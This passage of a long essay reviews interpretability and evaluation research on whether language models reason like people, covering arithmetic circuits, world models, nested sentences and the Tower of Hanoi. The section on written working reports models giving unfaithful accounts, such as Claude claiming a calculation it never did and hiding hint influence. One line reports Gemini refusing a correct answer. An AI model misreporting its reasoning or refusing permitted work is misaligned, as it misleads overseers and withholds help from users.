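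Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It doesn't move six places around a circle, even though it represents the months in one. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6 + 8" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer "14". The model uses the same 28 neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

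The experiment also shows that the method can fail after the addition, when the model converts the total into a month. On questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, it had still reached the correct total, 30, in 63 per cent of the tests. Someone who saw only the wrong month would not know that the addition was right.

Rewording a problem can also make a model fail. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations written as sums, word problems and Python code, and found a core of neurons that all three formats share. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction.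 So these models use the same method for sums and word problems, but some wordings fail to trigger it properly.

Longer numbers are harder because they need carrying. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for a carry inside Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers have published versions from each stage of its post-training. A simple classifier could read from the model's internal activity whether a column had a carry coming in. But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so Dalton also tried to change the carry and see whether the answer changed to match. On 64 pairs of problems, one technique produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases for an early version and 12.5 per cent for the final one. Another never produced it. Dalton acknowledges that the carry may be spread out in a form that these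 techniques can't alter, but there is no good evidence that the model uses it as a person does.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that developed an explicit carry after training on multiplication in a suitable format. It suggests that large models lack one because their training data never required it. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, likewise conclude that language models learn shortcuts for multiplication rather than the algorithm, starting with the shortcuts that need the fewest input tokens.

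Mistakes alone are poor evidence of the method that produced them. *Close enough?* (2026) reports an account of how models add, in which errors in ten-digit sums tend to leave a digit off by one because noise pushes a hidden carry signal across the boundary between two digits. A child who forgets to carry also gets a digit wrong by one, but for a different reason.

How numbers are split into tokens can also affect a model's internal methods. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), periodic number patterns appear in many different language models, but in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determines whether these patterns develop. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their findings might not hold for models that read one digit at a time, as people do when they add on paper. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that competence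 depends on how general a method is, whether or not the method is human.

### Planning a rhyme and counting to the margin

Some procedures inside models look much more like a person's. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

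Suppressing the "rabbit" feature at that point made the model write a different line ending in "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it, since "like" prepares for a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools miss some plans.

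The model picks the rhyme first and writes towards it, much as a poet might. This is evidence against the idea that a system which outputs one token at a time can't look beyond the next one. But the plan covers a single line, so it gives little evidence about whether a model can plan a novel whose first clue depends on an ending 300 pages later.

The same study found that the model used intermediate steps to answer a factual question. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and combined them with features for capitals to get Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. A direct association between Dallas and Austin was also active, so both a shortcut and a two-step inference contributed to the original answer.

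A model could hardly count characters the way a person does. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of fixed width, so predicting it well requires predicting where each line ends. A person sees the margin approaching, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many letters a token has.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. In one of their examples, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. A space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, which doesn't. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens and represent the running count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions. Another curve represents the line width. Attention then rotates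 one curve against the other so that they line up when a certain number of characters remain, and several such comparisons give a good estimate of the space left. Later layers compare that estimate with the length of the word the model is about to write.

To check this, the researchers replaced the model's pattern for the current count with the pattern for a different count, and the model changed its decision about breaking the line. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting, which they liken to optical illusions.

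Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that track the count to place cells, the neurons in a mouse's brain that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. The features also cover wider ranges as the count rises, much as animals distinguish large numbers less sharply than small ones. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mentions neuroscientists who use a many-dimensional torus, a shape at least as odd as Claude's curves, to describe how the human brain tracks location. At this level of detail, human methods don't look like human reasoning either, and nobody is aware of using them. It is therefore fairer to compare a model's curves with what neurons do than with how a person would explain the task.

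### From Othello boards to planetary orbits

Counting characters and adding numbers are narrow skills. A stronger claim is that next-token prediction gives a language model a "world model". This is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged or changes, and the language model uses it to produce its output.

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which squares were empty and what colour of disc was on each of the others, with an error rate under 2 per cent. The researchers then edited that activity to change the colour of a disc, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on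 the altered board. This is better evidence than the classifier's accuracy alone, because it shows that the model uses this information about the board to choose its output. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that such tests are too easy. They describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are almost never full. A program can therefore be nearly perfect at next-token prediction without having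 a world model.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They converted each ride's pickup and drop-off points into a sequence of turns through a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The predicted turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the models usually found the shortest route. The models' internal activity also appeared to encode the taxi's location.

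Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should allow some continuation after one route but not the other. The models did badly. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' predictions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a result, the models' route-finding broke down when the researchers forced detours. For Othello, a model trained on random games did far better on these tests than one trained on championship games, probably because random play reaches many more kinds of position.

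In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could go from describing the shapes of orbits, as Kepler did, to explaining them by a force, as Newton did. They simulated many solar systems, recorded each as a sequence of 1,000 positions, and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not seen.

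The researchers then trained the model further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point in its orbit. A model that had already learned Newton's law should need few such examples to get the other forces right. This one got them wrong, and the formula that best fitted its predictions was nonsense. The formula also changed from one sample of solar systems to another, which suggests that the model had learned a collection of local rules. The same approach showed that models trained on Othello tend to treat two boards alike if they allow the same legal moves, even when the discs are in different places.

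These results refute the claim that accurate prediction guarantees a coherent world model, but they don't show that prediction can't produce one. The simulated planets did not pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse, and a model that had learned only about ellipses could predict the positions as well as one that had learned about gravity. Training therefore did little to favor the second. People likewise used Kepler's laws to predict orbits well for most of a century before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces failed to appear even after training on 20 billion tokens, and looks for the cause in the assumptions built into the network. If that is the cause, the failure is specific to certain designs.

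The taxi and orbit models were also small, and each learned from only one kind of data. A chatbot was trained on textbooks that state Newton's law, so, like nearly every physics student, it can use the law without having discovered it from orbits.

The evidence for world models is compatible with the evidence for bags of rules. Nikankin and colleagues cite work that found an Othello model uses many separate heuristics to work out legal moves. Such a model can represent the board correctly in most positions and still fail in the ones its rules don't cover.

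### Whether the written working shows the method

These studies all concern what happens inside the network. Researchers can also compare a model's written chain of thought with a person's working, provided the text reflects how the model got its answer.

The steps a model writes out only sometimes match its internal computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a problem that required Claude to find the square root of 0.64. Claude's active internal features included one for the square root of 64, consistent with its written steps. Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily calculate. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted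 answer.

When models explain their answers, they also leave out things that influenced them. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested models with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) put hints in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

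People also give unreliable explanations. In an experiment from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. A false explanation therefore doesn't prove that a system reasons in a non-human way.

A model's written working can help it reach an answer even when it doesn't fully describe how the model got there. Dalton had three successive versions of Olmo-3 write out solutions to addition problems, then gave each version the others' working before asking for the answer. All three did best with the working from the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning. In another test, Dalton prevented the model from attending to particular parts of its working. Blocking statements about carries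 disturbed later predictions more in the final version than in the earliest one. However, an intermediate version was about as sensitive to those statements as the final one without a comparable gain in accuracy, so relying on the working doesn't guarantee a better answer.

The model writes down a carry and uses it in the next column, as children are taught to do in school, but Dalton found no carry inside the network that he could reliably control. So whether the model adds "like a person" depends on whether that means the written procedure or the calculation that produces each written step.

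In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking one's progress and changing how one represents the problem. They looked for these elements in well over 100,000 reasoning traces from models and in 54 records of people thinking aloud. People more often organised a problem into levels and monitored their progress, whereas models tended to work forward step by step. The difference was greatest on poorly defined problems, where the models' approach also worked worst. The research agents that never changed direction after their first ten hours, despite many critical reviews, fit this description.

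The human sample is small, at 54 records, and people leave out much of their thinking when they speak. The models' methods are also not fixed. When Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to follow the reasoning structures associated with success, performance on complex problems rose by up to 60 per cent. This means at least some of the difference between models and people came from the procedures the models used by default rather than the ones they were able to follow.

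### Where models resemble people

Language models often make the same mistakes in logic as people, which suggests that they don't work in a wholly alien way. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would prove that dogs, which also need water, are flowers. People tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion and to reject valid ones when they don't. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same tendency in several language models across three kinds of logic problem.

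The content of an argument influences both people and models, which counts against a contrast between human logic and machine association. It is weaker evidence that people and models share a procedure, because a model that learned from text by people with this bias might reproduce the bias without sharing its cause.

Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening to language. They fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a model's internal activity for the same sentences, then tested it on other sentences. On some of the recordings, the best transformers predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the measurements. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain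 better, which suggests that prediction is part of how people process language.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the brain recordings behind several such results. On one widely used set of recordings, two simple properties, a sentence's length and its position in the passage, accounted for much of the match between models and brain activity. Even a real match would show only that the two systems register similar information about a sentence. An electronic map and a taxi driver's memory might also hold similar information, although they find routes differently.

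Reading times show that language models can become less like people as they improve. People slow down at words they don't expect, and a language model's loss on a word predicts fairly well how much they slow down. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, found that among GPT-2 and similar models, the larger ones predicted the text more accurately, but their losses were a worse guide to reading times. Much of the discrepancy came from words such as names. A large model is trained on so much text that its loss on a rare surname can be low, while a person still pauses over it.

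## What test results show about competence

According to the fourth premise of the performance argument, competence depends on how reliably and how generally a system succeeds, whatever its method. Nobody can observe reliability or generality directly, so testers have to infer from a sample of answers how the system would do on other questions and under other conditions. In the autocomplete dispute, defenders tend to make this inference from exam scores and critics from silly mistakes.

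### A cheat and a nervous expert

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what people know of their language, from performance, what they manage to say and understand on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) gives everyday examples in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker occasionally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate "swim". Listeners also get lost in long, convoluted sentences whose grammar they know, because they run out of memory. But an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

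Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, since critics might object that only people have it. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or prepare well and fail because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers nearly always apply the distinction to successes. These researchers suspect that a model got a good score without the competence, but take a bad score as proof that it can't do the task.

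The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure. If testers can always blame nerves, no result could show that a system lacks an ability. Psychologists who study infants and animals deal with this by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. For example, babies may drop their toys because they don't know that things fall or because their hands are clumsy. So researchers showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected objects to fall.

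The same procedure can confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, possibly because their throats can't make the sounds. To test this, researchers placed a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so his throat was not the only obstacle. Firestone wants the same "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines.

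### What can hide a model's competence

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything outside the competence under test that makes a competent system fail. The most familiar kind is an extra demand in the task. They cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. In one version, the prompt showed both sentences and asked the model to answer 1 or 2. In the other, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences, without asking it a question. The second version often produced better results. Answering questions about grammar takes an additional skill beyond following it, and many people who speak well would struggle to explain why a sentence is wrong.

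A model may also answer wrongly because it has too little computation available. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 can run some of its layers repeatedly before it answers, and the user sets the number of repetitions. One test sentence describes someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, then had to buy larger jars because the blank "were too big". With the same weights and the same question, the model favoured "jars" for the blank after only a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

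Finally, one mechanism inside a network can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and then developed a method that works for any sum. For a while, the memorised answers kept interfering, so the networks still got new sums wrong, and their answers alone did not reveal that the general method was already in place.

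A client might reply that a wrong answer is no use to her, even if the system would do well under ideal conditions. A lawyer who knows the law but freezes in court still loses the case. When the question is whether a system can do a job, an auxiliary factor that masks its competence matters mainly if someone can remove it. Developers often can, by giving the model more computation, a clearer prompt or a tool.

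### Nested sentences

Chomsky used the distinction to explain why people can't follow sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Each clause sits in the middle of another, and linguists call this centre embedding. Chomsky held that such sentences are grammatical at any depth, and that people give up after one or two levels because their short-term memory is limited.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 on mildly nested sentences. In "The keys that the man holds are", the inner verb has to agree with "man" and the outer one with "keys". The researchers checked whether the model gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The largest GPT-2 was nearly perfect on short sentences like this one.

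They then added three words, such as "near the cabinet" after "the man". When the nouns before and after "man" were both plural, every model gave "hold" a higher probability than "holds" more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. People also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, but in an earlier experiment they had stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers are poor at processing nested structure. If so, GPT-2 was matching the verb to nearby nouns rather than to its subject.

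Andrew Lampinen replied that the people and the models had been tested differently. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw each sentence with no context. Lampinen put a few example sentences in the prompt and tested two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that, with two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people and the 70-billion-parameter version beat them on almost every structure. Lappin adds that two examples contain less information than the instructions the people received. The languages also differed, since the earlier human experiment was in Italian and the GPT-2 test was in English.

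Lampinen changed the models along with the prompt, so his result doesn't show that GPT-2 itself had the competence. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) kept the model fixed and varied only the examples in the prompt. It used sentences like "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy" and asked "Who saw who?" (the driver saw the student). With four levels of nesting, GPT-4 was right 19.5 per cent of the time with no examples and 84.5 per cent with five.

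Five examples could hardly teach a model English grammar, but they might suggest a shortcut, because the answer to Hardt's question is always the two nouns just before the first verb, whatever the structure of the sentence. So Hardt also asked about the next verb out, which requires skipping a noun and a verb. At four levels, GPT-4 never answered this correctly without examples, but was right 84 per cent of the time with 25. When he also varied the length of the noun phrases, so that counting words back from the verb wouldn't work, the best score at that depth was 63.5 per cent. He concludes that GPT-4 is closer than people are to the unlimited competence that Chomsky described, but that it is too early to say GPT-4 has it. Examples also made one model worse, lowering the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on the original question from 45.5 to 9.5 per cent.

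Results from later models have mostly settled this dispute in Lampinen's favour. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's view that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to everything earlier in the text. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported a test with 30 newly written sentences, including one about "the astronomy the ancients we revere studied", in which OpenAI's o1 used a tree diagram to analyse the structure. In this kind of test, limited memory now hides people's competence.

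### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy problem that were new to the models. One kind shows a change to a string of letters, such as A B C becoming A B E, and asks for the same change to another string, such as M N O. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is M N Q.

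Lewis and Mitchell objected that the ordinary alphabet appears everywhere in training text, so they gave models the same kind of analogy with a shuffled alphabet. Suppose the new alphabet begins q, m, f, t, a, k, z, d. Changing q m f to q m a moves the last letter forward two places, so t a k should become t a d. A model that falls back on the usual alphabet would answer t a m. The models scored lower on the shuffled version, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

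In their reply, Webb and colleagues attribute the failure to counting. To apply the rule, the model has to find k in an unfamiliar list and move two places along, and the models of the time were bad at tracking positions unless they could run a program. People have to count too, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page and point, so counting is easier for them than for the model.

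This explanation can be tested in the same way as the idea about Nim's throat. If counting is the problem, a model with a counting tool should solve the shuffled analogies, but a model that can't recognize the analogy should fail even with the tool. Webb and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved them. The code could find the letter two places after k, but the model still had to infer that the rule was "two places after".

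The original claim does need narrowing, though, because Lewis and Mitchell were right that success with the ordinary alphabet had not shown that a model could apply the relation to any sequence. The models in this exchange were GPT-3 and GPT-4. Current models write out such steps by default and can run code, which removes the obstacle that Webb and colleagues identified. A failure by a current model would therefore be better evidence against its grasp of analogy than GPT-4's failure was.

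### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many critics took as proof that "reasoning" models don't reason. The paper tested models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. On the Tower of Hanoi, models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well with a few disks and failed completely by about ten. Their chains of thought grew longer as disks were added, then became shorter near the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including a procedure for solving the puzzle in the prompt made little difference.

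A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. At roughly ten tokens a move, the fifteen-disk list would need about 330,000 tokens. The limit was 64,000, so no model could have passed at that size, however well it understood the puzzle. Alex Lawsen made this point in a reply that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He also asked models for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, and they wrote one.

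Lawsen also found an error in another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river and nobody may be left with someone else's partner. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple marked the models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen later described his reply as a joke that had got out of hand, with errors of its own, but this objection was correct.

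The token limit doesn't explain the failure at ten disks, because 1,023 moves take only about 10,000 tokens. Occasional slips might explain it, since a model that gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time would complete all 1,023 without an error only 0.6 per cent of the time. Few people could recite that many moves perfectly either. But slips alone wouldn't make a model cut its working short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Hanoi puzzle in stages, so that length was less of a problem. The models still began to fail at around eight disks, but they succeeded on solvable river crossings with more than a hundred pairs.

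Apple's river-crossing result came from a faulty test, but its Tower of Hanoi result partly reflected a real weakness in carrying out long procedures. Systems built on language models have since overcome that weakness, as in the million-move run described earlier. A current agent can also solve the Hanoi puzzle by writing and running a program, but this is poor evidence that it can work out a solution for itself, because the program is in many textbooks. An unfamiliar puzzle of similar difficulty would test that better.

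### Mistakes that prediction explains

People can recognise that a very unlikely sentence is correct and that a common mistake is wrong. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", which people often say even though they know it is wrong. If a model were only estimating what text is likely, it should have trouble distinguishing correct sentences from likely ones, and its accuracy should depend on how likely the right answer is.

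In one task from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been moved thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "stay" became "fgnl". The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

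Probability theory predicts this effect for a good predictor that cannot decode with certainty. Suppose the coded letters favour the right sentence over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar sentence is 50 times as common in text. The predictor should then give the right sentence a probability of only 20/(20 + 50), or 29 per cent. If the more common sentence is the right one, the letters and its frequency both favour it, giving odds of 1,000 to 1. A system that decoded every letter with certainty would do equally well on common and rare sentences. The gap therefore shows both a bias towards likely text and an unreliable method of decoding.

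Auxiliary factors don't explain this result well. Both kinds of message came with the same instructions and code, so any extra demand should have affected both about equally. The autocomplete view predicted the difference in advance and explains why it occurs.

In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested whether the effect persists in a model trained to reason. OpenAI's o1 decoded 92 per cent of the likely messages and 47 per cent of the unlikely ones. It did much better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between likely and unlikely messages was wider, at 45 percentage points instead of 38. o1 also used more tokens on the unlikely messages, as if they were harder problems.

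Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, found a similar gap in reading, and one model that almost closed it. They wrote 360 nested sentences in pairs with the same grammar. In the plausible sentences, mice evade cats and trucks hit cars. In the implausible ones, the researchers swapped the verbs, so that elephants neigh and mailmen prescribe medicine. With one level of nesting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 99.2 per cent of simple questions about who did what in the plausible sentences and 95.4 per cent in the implausible ones. With six levels, the figures were 80.9 and 43.0 per cent.

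This is what one would expect if the model works out the grammar when it can and otherwise relies on what usually happens. When Claude wrote a chain of thought, the figures at six levels became 94.6 and 91.9 per cent. But thinking helped the Gemini and DeepSeek models more on the plausible sentences than on the implausible ones. Gemini sometimes refused to give the correct answer on the grounds that nobody in the sentence would do such a thing. Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers. Plausibility helped them at some levels and hurt them at others, but the test used only eight sentences, too few to conclude much about people.

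Models have improved since these tests. A current agent can solve the cipher by running a two-line program that shifts every letter, and the program is equally accurate for likely and unlikely messages. The bias toward likely text should be harder to remove in work that has no exact procedure. For example, a model summarising a contract with one very unusual clause might instead describe the clause that such contracts normally contain.

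*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) describes a different failure, in which a model explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when asked to fill in the missing word of such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and it correctly said so when asked whether the word rhymed.

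Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to apply a concept it had defined correctly. For recognising examples of the concept, the failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing. Guessing between two options is wrong half the time, so a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong. The rate was 0.40 for both writing new examples and editing existing ones.

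A person who can define an ABAB rhyme scheme is very unlikely to fail this way when applying it. A text predictor might, because its training text can contain thousands of copies of the definition but none of a new poem. Some of the failures may still have causes other than a lack of competence. A model receives tokens and never hears words, and most of the seven answered without a long chain of thought. In a check of how often models disagreed with their own earlier answers, models trained to reason did so much less than GPT-4o. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Anyone can repeat the test on a new model by asking for a definition and then for an application.

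### A machine that looks everything up

Success on a test can also mislead. The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he imagined a machine that has to converse by typing for an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that would fit into the hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would seem as intelligent as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

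No language model can work by storing an answer for every possible prompt. GPT-3 already had far too many possible ten-token inputs for that, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Most of those are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible prompts, ten million times the number of tokens in a training run of ten trillion. The largest models have trillions of parameters, so they can't hold that many answers either. When a model does well on a large sample of prompts that nobody has written before, it must compute most of its answers by a method that covers many cases.

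Ruling out Block's machine doesn't establish that a model reasons, because its method could still be shallow. Even the word-pair table produces sentences that nobody has written before, and a model could combine partial memories with rules of thumb that work on most questions.

Block's example proves that behaviour alone can't guarantee intelligence, since two systems could give identical answers throughout a test and produce them in completely different ways. New questions wouldn't expose his machine, because it already stores an answer to every question that fits into the hour, and it would fail only if the test ran longer. A table that large couldn't exist, and a small one, such as a table of memorised sums, would soon lack the answer to a question. A real system's success on many new questions is therefore good evidence of a general method, though not proof.

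### Exams made for people

Bar examiners can rely on a few days of testing, even though a lawyer's career lasts decades, because people who have the tested skills usually have others that the exam doesn't test. Someone who can apply contract law to an invented case can almost certainly also read a client's letter, notice that a page is missing and remember what was agreed that morning. Exams don't check for these abilities because nearly every candidate has them.

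In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this inference may fail for machines. By "jagged" she means that models do very well on some problems and fail on others that seem similar. One skill often predicts another in people, but frequently doesn't in models. Exams for people also rest on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says we are used to inferring broad competence from one sophisticated performance, which we can do with people but not with machines.

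Mancoridis and colleagues make this argument more precisely. A short test works for people because they misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a good examiner picks questions that catch all of them. If everyone who misunderstands the ABAB rhyme scheme also gets its definition wrong, asking for the definition is enough. But if a model can misunderstand the scheme in a way no person does, it may answer every question correctly without understanding the concept.

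The argument also applies to failures. Firestone mentions machines that could easily solve college mathematics problems but failed to add up seven ones. A person who failed at that sum probably couldn't do college mathematics either. Critics who cite one childish mistake to dismiss everything else a model does assume, like companies that advertise exam results, that a result indicates the same abilities in a machine as in a person.

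An exam could be valid for machines, but someone has to show that it is. Researchers could test many different models and check whether their exam results predict how well they do the job. The correlation among human candidates doesn't establish that the same holds for models.

Comparisons also go wrong when the human standard is imaginary. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation". He says AI researchers have scrutinized machine performance but paid little attention to how they choose and score the human performance they compare it with. As a result, a machine can fail a test for making mistakes that people also make.

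*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different inference, from human-level results to human-like methods, which it calls the "ascription fallacy". The paper applies LAPITHS, a framework for scoring how closely a system resembles human cognition, to a model called Centaur. Other researchers had made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments, and proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

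In one experiment, presented as a game, the player picks one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may or may not hand over treasure. The odds of getting treasure change slowly during the game. Centaur, a language model, predicts people's choices well and reproduces the way they depart from the best strategy, so it scores 0.96 out of 1 for matching human behaviour.

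For structure, Da Pelo and colleagues ask whether Centaur has four features that theories of human learning require: it adjusts its estimates a little after each reward, plans using the odds of reaching each planet, remembers its first choice until the outcome, and has a memory as limited as a person's. They find only the third, which gives a structure score of 0.17. The breadth score is 0.37. The overall score is 0.42, with half the weight on structure and a quarter each on behaviour and breadth.

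The gap between 0.96 and 0.17 supports their claim that similar behaviour doesn't establish a similar mechanism. Their second argument is weaker. They report that ordinary language models, with no fine-tuning on the experiments, predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur. The best of these models had a loss of 0.54, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.69 for guessing between two options. But these models had access to a file that listed which aliens would pay out in each round. When the researchers removed that information, the same model's loss rose to 0.67, which is little better than guessing.

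LAPITHS also doesn't measure the competence that matters for work, since it lowers Centaur's score for having a better memory than a person. The accuracy score is 1/(1 + |Δ|), where Δ is the difference between the machine's result and the human one, so it falls by the same amount whether the machine is worse or better. On a test where people get 70 per cent, a machine with 100 per cent and a machine with 40 per cent would both score 0.77. This makes sense for choosing a model of the human mind, as Da Pelo and colleagues want to do, but an employer would have no reason to treat those two machines alike.

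### Better evidence than a score

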